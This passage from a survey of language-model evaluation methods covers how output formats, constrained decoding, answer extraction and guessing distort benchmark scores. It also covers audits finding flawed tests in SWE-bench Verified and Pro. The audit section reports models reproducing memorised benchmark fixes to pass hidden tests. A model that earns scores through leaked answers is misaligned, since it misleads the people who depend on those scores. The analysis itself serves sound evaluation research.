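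The same model gained 13.5 points on the logic puzzles when the prompt asked for JSON. In a check of 100 puzzles that it solved only in a structured format, most of its free-form failures were genuine reasoning errors, so the template probably helped it work through the clues. Some of the open models' gains have simpler explanations. OLMo-3.1-32B guessed without reasoning in 16% of its free-form puzzle answers, and requiring a reasoning field prevented that.

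In the writing task, asking five models to write in LaTeX lowered the scores an LLM judge gave them by 4.8 to 15.7 points. The scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the markup before judging, so the judge was not simply penalising LaTeX commands.

### Truncation and interference

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the tax depends on how close a model is to its limits. The main experiment used 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH competition set. Because a JSON prompt is usually much longer than an ordinary one, Fan added a control prompt, written in prose, that asked for the same contents as the JSON schema (the known values, the approach, and each step with a check) but left the format free.

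| Model | Short prompt, free-form | Detailed prompt, free-form | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 8 points from the longer instructions and another 28 in JSON. That looks like strong evidence that JSON interferes with reasoning, but most of the second loss was truncation. The software stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON answers. Fan then raised the limit:

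| Haiku's answers | Length limit | Cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 2,048 tokens | 49% | 52.5% |
| JSON | 4,096 tokens | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON | 8,192 tokens | 2% | 84.0% |
| Free-form, short prompt | 2,048 tokens | 0% | 88.7% |

With enough room, Haiku's JSON score is higher than the 80.7% it got from the detailed prose prompt. The remaining gap to the short prompt is 4.7 points, or about five problems. The three runs behind each average reuse the same 100 problems, so their error bars don't measure how the result would vary with different problems. A gap of five problems might be an accident of sampling, though a gap of 36 points is far too large to be one.

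Truncation also explains why Haiku's results got worse and Sonnet's did not, although the two models solve about the same number of problems. On the problems that both got right, Sonnet's median answer took 94 tokens and Haiku's took 665, so Haiku had much less room for the extra fields.

GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence of interference. The token limit cut off none of its JSON answers, and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens only moved its score from 34% to 36%. But the size of its loss depended heavily on the schema. In a separate batch, it scored 59.0% with free-form answers, 58.3% with a light schema containing one reasoning field, 47.1% with a medium schema and 36.3% with the full one. JSON syntax alone barely lowered its score, and the difficulty seems to come from filling in many prescribed fields while solving the problem.

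This also explains why the two studies seem to conflict. Haiku 4.5 lost up to 36 points in Fan's tests but none in those of Lee and colleagues, who used simple schemas and allowed 8,192 tokens. With a light schema, Haiku lost no points in Fan's tests either.

The claim that Sonnet is unaffected is less certain. When Fan later repeated the full-schema condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes this to a change in how Anthropic served the model. It's hard to say which result reflects the model without knowing what changed.

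#### A small drop at the frontier

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% with free-form answers to 91.0% in JSON. It answered ten problems correctly only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that was not significant in a paired test (*p* = 0.09).

Adding the GPQA Diamond questions makes the total 27 against 12, which is significant (*p* = 0.024), but Fan describes this pooling as exploratory. With a third benchmark added, the difference is no longer significant (*p* = 0.17). The results are consistent with either a small drop in performance or no drop for a strong model near the limit of its ability.

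### Formats that leave no room for reasoning

Many interfaces let a model call a function, such as a calculator or a calendar, by writing the function's name and its inputs in a fixed format. A developer can let the model decide whether to call the function or force it to do so. Fan compared several ways of getting GPT-4o-mini to submit its answers to the 100 maths problems:

| Interface | Accuracy | Median tokens |
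|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 60% | 752 |
| OpenAI's JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
| Full schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When forced to call the function, GPT-4o-mini wrote only the function's inputs, with no working before them. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so for 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. It scored 59% when it reasoned in one turn and called the function in the next. The fall to 10% therefore measures how well the model does competition maths with almost no visible working, and is only weak evidence about its ability to use functions. Haiku scored 88% through Claude's interface, which allows text before a function call.

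The order of fields can have the same effect. In every JSON-mode response that Tam and colleagues collected on the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its answer first, so the text that looked like reasoning came too late to inform it. The model scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in ordinary text.

Such collapses are unsurprising because models can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. *CRANE* (2025) proves that a grammar which permits only final answers reduces the set of problems a language model can solve. Lee and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>. These are problems that a fixed number of layers of simple parallel operations can solve, however long the input. Problems that require long chains of dependent steps are thought to lie outside this class.

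*CRANE* also shows that adding rules for reasoning text to the grammar can always preserve the model's reasoning ability while keeping the final output valid. On two symbolic reasoning benchmarks, its decoding method beat both strict constrained decoding and ordinary decoding by up to 10 percentage points.

### Valid answers that are wrong

The smallest models have the least spare capacity for handling an output format. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on simple generated tasks such as two-step sums, object tracking and true-or-false logic. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other the software enforced a schema with only an answer field.

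Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of answers that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A developer who monitors only whether the software can read the answers would think the system had improved.

Enforcement affected the models differently, which the average doesn't show. It lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 20 points but raised SmolLM2-1.7B's, because SmolLM2-1.7B had handled the JSON request so badly without enforcement.

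In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid whether or not the software enforced the schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one. Of the 104 incorrect entries with enforcement, 102 had the wrong duration and no other error.

This looks more like a specific fault than competition between formatting and the task, which is Ray's interpretation. The model got dates, times and names right and failed on one field. A mask also can't change an output that already satisfies it, and all the unenforced outputs satisfied the schema. The two conditions must therefore have differed in something that the validity check ignores, and the constrained decoder may, for instance, have imposed a different field order or different spacing. The choice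 of decoder can affect accuracy, since SmolLM2's accuracy in the main experiment changed when Ray switched to another constrained decoder.

### When blocking tokens raises the score

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking tokens can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the correct answer satisfies the constraint. They argue that critics have been wrong to blame token blocking for accuracy losses.

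The proof follows from the formula for the mask. Let *Y*\* be the correct answer, written exactly as the grader expects, and let *Z<sub>t</sub>* be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* on the way to it. At each step, the mask divides the probability of the correct token by *Z<sub>t</sub>*, so

$$P_C(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\ge P(Y^*)$$

because every *Z<sub>t</sub>* is at most 1. Suppose the answer key says 28, and the model writes 28 with probability 40%, 28.00 with probability 50% and 27 with probability 10%. If the grader rejects 28.00, the model scores 40% on average. A mask that allows only whole numbers blocks the decimal point after 28, and the score rises to 90%. The same conclusion holds under greedy decoding, since a mask leaves the most probable token alone whenever it is allowed.

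The guarantee fails if the mask rules out the right answer, as a whole-number mask would rule out 0.375 in the tap question. The guarantee also covers only the final answer. If the mask applies to the reasoning as well, it may block good lines of reasoning along with bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that it could then help or hurt.

#### Where the gains came from

In experiments with ten open models, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding when the prompt and format stayed fixed. The largest gains came from making unreadable answers readable. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K with JSON requested and 86.7% with JSON enforced, because the software could parse only 0.2% of its answers when JSON was only requested. Nguyen and colleagues count valid JSON as a failure if the model wraps it in code-block markers, which is strict, since many testers would strip the markers.

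When models reasoned in ordinary text and put only the answer in JSON, enforcing the format made little difference to most of them. Larger gains came from what the paper calls validity constraints, which use facts about the possible answers. In the last-letter task, the tester knows that every answer has four letters. Blocking answers of any other length raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing JSON alone had not changed it.

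Some of those corrected answers had been copying errors. One model listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya" as its answer, and the constraint restored the missing letter. A tester who wants to know whether the model found the letters might welcome that correction. But the constraint gives the model information that other models may not have, so scores with and without it are not comparable.

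In a small test with film reviews, accuracy fell when the mask and the prompt disagreed. The prompt for all four models specified the labels "Positive" and "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while one that allowed only substitutes, such as "Good" or "Disappointing", lowered it by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

### Which comparison each study makes

Most of these results are compatible because the experiments make different comparisons. Tam and colleagues and Fan mainly compare free-form answers with answers in a requested format, so their losses include the effects of longer instructions and of reasoning inside fields. Nguyen and colleagues keep the request and change only the blocking, so their finding that blocking helps doesn't conflict with the finding that the request hurts. They also see a gap between free-form and JSON reasoning and attribute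 it to the prompt.

The studies also treat badly formatted answers differently. Lee and colleagues give credit for a correct answer wherever they can find it, which removes the main advantage of constrained decoding. Nguyen and colleagues give no credit unless the format is right. The two-step sums in the study by Ray show how much this matters, since the same answers support either conclusion:

| What the grader accepts | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
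|---|---|---|
| A correct answer in any format | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Only a correct answer in valid JSON | 3.3% | 5.3% |

Enforcement lowers the score by 27 points under the first rule and raises it by 2 points under the second. Which rule is better depends on what the test is for, as with the 3/8 answer to the tap question.

The difficulty of the questions matters too. Fan reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) used causal inference and found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Fan's own GSM8K results agree. The four models scored at least 90% with free-form answers, and JSON changed their scores by no more than four points. Failing to detect an effect doesn't rule one out, but a tester who uses easy questions, a simple schema and a generous length limit should expect a small one.

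Ray's calendar result is still hard to reconcile with the proof. Blocking lowered the score there by 43.5 points even though the unenforced answers were already valid, which shouldn't happen under the proof if everything else stays the same. The enforced XML answers from GPT-5.4-nano are less of a problem for the proof, because the mask covered the reasoning field as well as the answer. Both cases show that a tester can't assume blocking is harmless just because an ideal version would be.

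### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a format interferes with reasoning, a tester can let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. The tester can make two calls, one to solve the problem and another to convert the answer. The model can also start a single response in ordinary text and switch to the format at the end. Some models have a thinking mode that produces reasoning before the visible answer.

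Fan tested a prompt that told the model to think first and then write JSON, and measured how much of the loss it recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{delayed}-\text{JSON throughout}}{\text{free-form}-\text{JSON throughout}}$$

Haiku 4.5 scored 89.0% in free form, 54.3% in JSON throughout and 82.0% with delayed formatting, so delaying the formatting recovered 80% of the lost score. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6%, 37.4% and 56.7% in the same three conditions, a recovery of 87%.

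Some of that recovery may have other causes. Raising the length limit alone recovered 87% of Haiku's loss, so delayed formatting may have helped it mainly by saving space. The delayed prompt was also less than a third as long as the prompt with the full schema. GPT-4o-mini did just as well with the light schema without the delay, so a simpler request might explain much of its gain.

The two-call method tested by Lee and colleagues significantly improved accuracy over a single structured answer in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points on average, more than it had fallen when the structured format was requested. The second call probably also completed or clarified some unclear answers from the first. On the writing task, the method reduced losses from 4.8–15.7 points to 0.5–7.0 points.

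Thinking mode also nearly removed the loss in maths scores caused by requiring a format. The six open models' average MATH-500 scores in a required format were at most about 3 points below their free-form scores. Thinking mode was less reliable on other tasks, and it significantly worsened 11 of the 72 comparisons. Long reasoning can bring back truncation. OLMo-3-7B's free-form score on the science questions fell from 43.3% to 31.8% with thinking on, perhaps because the reasoning used up the 8,192 available tokens.

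Small models also score higher when the format leaves room for reasoning. Ray ran a side experiment on four small models, with 20 problems per task for each model. Accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema and 36.5% with a schema that had room for a short rationale. When the models solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards, accuracy was 40.7% and every output was valid.

Enforcing JSON only on the answer can work even where reasoning in JSON almost always fails. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task, where it scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside enforced JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text and only the answer had to follow the format. Qwen3-8B scored about the same on GSM8K either way, at 90.9% and 91.4%.

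Restricting even part of a model's reasoning may hurt its performance. The method in *CRANE* lets a model reason in words but restricts the formulas it writes along the way. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports that these restrictions stopped models from using a rounding function they needed and led them to misuse the functions they were allowed. Constraining only the final answer improved performance by up to 32%, though the researchers graded the formulas by hand.

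Having the model reason first and then converting its answer in a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. The model that converts the answer can also introduce mistakes, as Tam and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B. Switching from reasoning to the required format within one response added fewer than 15 tokens in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

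## Multiple choice and answer extraction

The same model can get different scores on multiple-choice questions depending on which of several methods testers use to read its answer, even though a one-letter answer seems to avoid most formatting problems. For small open models the differences are usually a few percentage points, but a scoring rule that doesn't fit the prompt can lower the score by more than 60 points. The format can also overstate ability, since a model can guess or pick the option nearest to a wrong result.

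### Six readings of one answer

Suppose the tap question comes with four options, in litres an hour: A is 9, B is 0.375, C is 1.875 and D is 0.9. The model writes, "That is 9 litres a day, so option A is the daily rate. Dividing by 24 gives 0.375 litres an hour." A person reading this would record B as the answer.

First-token scoring ignores the text and picks whichever of the four letters had the highest probability as the model's first token. Here nearly all the probability goes to opening words such as "That", so the method compares the small probabilities left for the letters, perhaps 2% for A and 1% for B.

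Full-text scoring places the text of each option after "Answer:", multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, and compares the products. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, "9", a probability of 0.2, and gives the three tokens of the correct answer, "0.375", probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The product for "0.375" is 0.135, so the shorter, wrong answer wins. If the tester corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, "0.375" scores 0.51 and wins.

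The remaining methods extract a letter from what the model wrote, using either a pattern or another language model.

| Scoring method | Recorded answer |
|---|---|
| Most probable letter as first token | A |
| Most probable full text | A |
| Most probable full text, corrected for length | B |
| Letter after "the answer is" | none |
| First standalone letter in the text | A |
| Another model reads the response | B |

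Researchers use rules that would misread this response. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) looks for a letter after a Japanese word for "answer" and, as a last resort, takes the first standalone letter anywhere in the text. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026) searches the final 300 characters and accepts a letter that follows "option", so it would also record A.

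Checking a sample by hand helps, but the sample has to be large. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports a manual check of 200 responses, which found that the extraction rules were correct on 98.5% of them. Three errors in 200 are consistent with a true error rate from 0.3% to 4%. The study covered 31 models, so the sample had only six or seven responses per model, too few to notice if the rules failed on one model's style.

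### First-token scores and written answers

First-token scoring made sense for early language models, which could only continue text and often didn't produce a usable answer. Models trained to follow instructions may open with "Sure" or refuse to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token scores with written answers on MMLU for models told to give only a single letter. The last row of the table comes from a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

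| Model | Questions where the two readings differ | First-token score | Written-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

The first-token and written-answer readings of Llama 2 7B disagree on half the questions, yet the model's scores under the two readings differ by only six points. On many of those questions both readings must be wrong, and on others the first-token reading is right. Gemma 7B usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its letter came later. When Wang, Hu and colleagues read Gemma's third token instead, the results became slightly more stable, but they were still less stable than the written answers.

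First-token readings can also be biased toward the answer shown in the prompt's example. Wang, Ma and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B survey questions about public issues with a template ending in "Answer: C". The first-token reading was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

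Written answers can also score lower. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it scored zero on that subject when the researchers graded its text. That score is a fair measure of the model's behavior but a poor measure of its knowledge.

The same mismatch can occur when the software reads text. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to reason before answering questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science problems, but scored only the first character of each response. Average accuracy was 14.2%, compared with 79.6% for prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. When asked to reason, all five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

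Searching the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is" brought the average back to 75.5%. The researchers also tried adding "Final answer:" to each response and letting the model generate one letter, which gave 80.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase search gave 71.0% and the second method gave 89.6%. The phrase search scored lower because this model had often repeated itself until it hit the length limit, without ever writing an answer.

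### Agreement with human readers

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) tested how well these methods match human readings of a response. Eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,700 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, under four prompts. Four people read a sample of 1,000 responses and recorded the answer in each response, or "no valid answer".

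The study compared three kinds of method with these readings: first-token scoring after the word "Answer:", a list of 18 patterns, and xFinder, a pair of language models trained to extract answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

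| Method | No format requested | Reasoning, then a letter | Letter in a set format | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.747 | – | 0.941 | 0.904 |
| Patterns | 0.907 | 0.843 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 0.958 | 0.897 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| Second human reader | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

All the methods work well when the prompt makes models answer in a set format and get worse when models write freely, while human readers hardly get worse. The low first-token figure of 0.747 is only partly due to reading errors. With no format requested, a model may explain itself before choosing, and its answer can then differ from the letter it would have given immediately.

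Extraction errors also change what the tester would conclude about prompts. These are the eight models' average scores on MMLU-Redux:

| Prompt | Patterns | xFinder | Responses that no pattern matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 57.8% | 59.7% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning, then a letter | 57.6% | 60.3% | 8.2% |
| Letter in a set format | 57.7% | 58.0% | 0.6% |
| Five solved examples | 60.3% | 60.7% | 0.8% |

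A tester who extracts answers with patterns would conclude that reasoning didn't help, since the score was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with only a letter. With xFinder, reasoning raises the score by 2.3 points. In science and mathematics subjects, reasoning adds 3.6 points with xFinder and 1.3 with patterns. In the humanities, reasoning lowers the score by 2.1 points with patterns and doesn't change it with xFinder.

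The patterns also work better for some models than others. When models reasoned first, switching from patterns to xFinder raised Llama 2 7B's score from 37.7% to 43.7%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 75.2% to 75.8%. The switch also cut SmolLM2-1.7B's lead over Llama 2 7B from 7.5 points to 3.0. Molfese and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models but didn't test any.

### Responses with no clear answer

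No method can extract an answer from some responses because they don't give one clear answer. The human readers found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 responses, and in 29 of the 250 where the model reasoned first. Of those 29, 11 contradicted themselves, 10 reached the 512-token limit, 7 didn't engage with the options and 1 was a refusal.

One model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, and finished with "Answer: B. Africa". Another declared each of four statements about a cubic function to be the correct answer. A third calculated a probability of 0.91 and noted that it wasn't among the choices. A tester needs a rule for such cases before grading begins, and it's not obvious that the figurine answer deserves zero. The human readers' instructions were to treat a contradiction as no valid answer.

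xFinder nearly always finds an answer anyway. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose final letter contradicted the reasoning and another 1,000 that argued for several options. The larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer.

The extractor also sometimes answers the question itself. When given text that only listed the options and stated that one of them was right, it chose a letter 58.9% of the time. Those choices matched the answer key 68.2% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The tested model can therefore get credit for correct answers that came from the extractor.

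xFinder's scores aren't necessarily too low. The tool disagreed with people mainly by extracting an answer where they found none, and that error can raise a model's score but not lower it. Molfese and colleagues suggest, however, that the models' true accuracy in science may be higher than xFinder reports, because the tool is imperfect.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) also found, through a human check, that its LLM judge gave too much credit to multiple-choice answers. It replaced the judge with pattern matching, which failed to find an option in only 1.5% of 345,600 responses, and in at most 4.2% for any one model.

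### Scoring only the well-formed answers

A tester who can't read some answers may be tempted to leave them out. Let *f* be the share of well-formed answers, *a*<sub>1</sub> their accuracy and *a*<sub>0</sub> the accuracy of the rest. The model's true accuracy is

$$f a_1+(1-f)a_0$$

Counting unreadable answers as wrong gives *f a*<sub>1</sub>. In *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) propose dividing that score by *f* to get *a*<sub>1</sub>. They asked GPT-3.5 to answer MMLU questions with the text of an option instead of its letter. Only 23.17% of its answers followed the format, and 12.71% of all its answers were both well-formed and correct, so its estimated accuracy was 12.71%/0.2317, or about 54.9%. When it answered with letters, it followed the format 96.56% of the time and had an estimated accuracy of 68.6%.

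The estimate is correct only if the unreadable answers are right as often as the readable ones. If the unreadable answers were all wrong, GPT-3.5's true accuracy with option texts would be 12.7%, and if they were all right, it would be 89.5%. Do and colleagues' reliability formula doesn't narrow this range, because it treats the well-formed answers as a random sample, and questions that make a model break the format may be harder or easier than the others.

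Mistral-7B followed the option-text format in only 2.03% of its answers, and its estimated accuracy was 8.4%, about a third of what guessing would give. With letters, its estimated accuracy was 46.1%. The few well-formed option-text answers were clearly not typical, so the tester would learn more by reading some of the other 98%.

Missing answers cause the same problem for stated confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models for the probability that their answer was right and recorded the share of replies in which software could find a number. For Mistral-7B, one paraphrase of the prompt reduced that share to 0.2% on film reviews and 0.6% on news headlines. Under three other prompts, the share was at least 80% in 12 of 15 tests. Averaging across prompts would give 60% to 70%, which would hide the fact that the calibration error leaves out nearly every reply to one prompt.

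The researchers therefore excluded any test where fewer than 80% of replies contained a number. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options, the five models' remaining confidence figures averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. The first-character scoring used for accuracy may explain some of that gap, but the gap is probably too large to come from scoring alone.

### Guessing and lucky answers

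All the errors so far concern which answer the software records. Even a perfect reading can overstate ability, because a model that guesses among *c* options is right 1/*c* of the time. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*c*, so

$$k=\frac{s-1/c}{1-1/c}$$

Correcting for guessing on a test with four options turns a score of 25% into zero and a score of 62.3% into 49.7%. The correction never changes the order of models on one test, but it matters when a tester compares tests with different numbers of options, or multiple choice with open answers. It also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can only rule out two of the four options on every question scores 50%, and still scores 33% after the correction.

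In *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, Zhang and Nguyen at Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave credit only if a model chose the right option and its reasoning was also right, as judged by a Claude model with a reference explanation. They tested 21 models on 448 GPQA science questions and 500 questions about AWS products. The stricter grading lowered scores by 10 to 26 points on GPQA and by 9 to 45 points on the AWS questions.

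The table compares the GPQA results with the correction for guessing.

| Model | Right answer | Corrected for guessing | Right answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 48.9% | 31.9% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9% | 31.9% | 22.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 38.4% | 17.9% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6% | 7.5% | 8.9% |

The last two columns are within three points of each other for 15 of the 21 models. So guessing alone would predict most of the fall on GPQA, and the fall doesn't suggest the models understand much less than a corrected score implies. Llama 3.3 70B is the main exception.

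Guessing can't explain the larger drops on the AWS questions. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 70.4% to 25.0%, whereas correcting for guessing would lower its score only to about 60%. It may have chosen many answers for bad reasons, but the stricter score also depends on how well a model explains its answers. One of the published prompts limits the reasoning to four or five sentences, which leaves little room to explain why every other option is wrong.

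Some right answers were luck. One GPQA question asks how many oxygen atoms the product of a reaction contains. A model named the wrong product, but both molecules have one oxygen atom, so it chose the right option.

Multiple choice can also give a model credit for a wrong calculation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) posed the same 670 problems with four options and as calculations to carry out in code. Accuracy was higher with options, even after correction for guessing and even though calculated answers only had to be within 20% of the key. Models often reached the same badly wrong number in both versions and, when given options, picked the nearest one. The correction doesn't remove this advantage because it only accounts for blind guessing.

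### Open questions and what they cost

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models shown only the answer options, without the question, can often pick the correct one on popular benchmarks. It proposes hiding the options, letting the model answer freely, and having a second model check whether the response matches a reference answer. This significantly changed the rankings of several models.

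In one procedure from *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a model answers without seeing the options, and a second model then matches its answer to one of them. The second model is instructed to choose the closest option if the answer is imperfect, which could bring back the nearest-option problem. Comparing the response only with the reference answer avoids this.

Open answers can also make a model look worse than it is. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, originally used exact match on 11 questions with written answers and rejected "the entire limb" because the key was "entire_limb". After the researchers listed the options, the share of models that got one question right without the policy rose from 0% to 96%. Exact match may have rejected correct answers that were worded differently, or the list may have made the answer easy to guess. Even with the options listed, only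 11 of 28 models got another of these questions right without the policy, and 15 did when given the relevant clause.

*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, reports that the UK AI Security Institute relies more on open questions than on multiple choice. Answers are typically 100–400 words long, and graders can mark them correct, partially correct, incorrect or refused. A wrong multiple-choice letter doesn't show why a model failed, but counting refusals separately and reading the failed answers helps testers see whether the model lacked information or tools, or had learned not to try.

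The main cost is grading. Each question needs written guidance on what counts as correct, and the institute usually revises questions and guidance through two or three rounds of trial answers. Having experts grade every response would be too expensive, so a language model does most of the grading and experts check its work, typically by grading 50 answers per question set for a new AI system. The institute repeats this check when a system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, because an automated grader that works well on a weak model's answers may not work on a stronger model's.

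## Audits of published scores and reporting conventions

Checks of the answer key, the harness or the rule for counting successes have shown that several well-known benchmark scores did not mean what they appeared to mean. Some of these effects are much larger than most of the format losses described earlier. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another, on the same puzzle games on the same day. Most papers describe their set-up in too little detail for readers to notice such problems.

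### Tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the problem, edits the code and gets credit only if the result passes hidden tests. Those tests usually come from the original human fix, so they may check details that aren't in the description.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) audited the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description left out. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

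One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a model that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. Another description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the fixes for two other bugs.

#### The ceiling for a model without leaked answers

The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score

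$$\frac{500-82}{500}=83.6\%$$

In the six months before the audit, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The 80.9% score is less than three points below the ceiling, so progress may have slowed mainly because few solvable problems remained.

The ceiling is only approximate. OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might pass some of them by guessing a function name from the style of the surrounding code. The other 362 problems could also have flaws, but o3 solved them consistently, so a model can pass their tests. Many testers also leave some problems out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, reports results on only the 484 problems that run properly on its systems, which puts the ceiling between 83.1% and 86.4%, depending on how many of the 16 missing problems are flawed.

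A score well above the ceiling means the model passed many flawed tests. *SWE Bench*, a page of personal notes and therefore a weak source, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 94%, or about 470 problems. Even if the model solved all 418 of the other problems, it must have passed at least 52 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have memorized the answers in training or inferred the hidden requirements from the code, or the audit may have been too strict and flagged some sound problems.

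OpenAI has direct evidence that models remembered some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some fixes or descriptions. GPT-5 had the answers in its own prompt and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The test shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores.

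Some flawed problems can therefore inflate a published score while others lower it. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. Its published score of 80% includes those 31 passes, which it may not have earned, but it solved 369 of the other 418 problems, or 88%.

An Epoch AI review called the benchmark's error rate relatively low, but Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". An error rate of 16% has little effect on the results when models fail half the problems. But a model that scores 81% fails only 95 problems, and errors in the benchmark could account for up to 82 of those failures.

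Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review model-written fixes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, along with the original human fixes. The model-written fixes came from five models, and maintainers would have rejected many of them. Maintainers require more than a working fix, so not every rejection means that the tests missed a bug.

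#### The replacement had similar problems

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 longer tasks. It withdrew that advice in July, after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the full set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true number could be higher.

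If none of these tasks were solvable, the ceiling would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. The best models had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Scores can exceed the ceiling partly because some of the broken tasks have tests lax enough to pass incomplete fixes. The agents considered this the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Counting those tasks as solvable raises the ceiling to 76.7% and 75.3% respectively, so the top model must still have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults.

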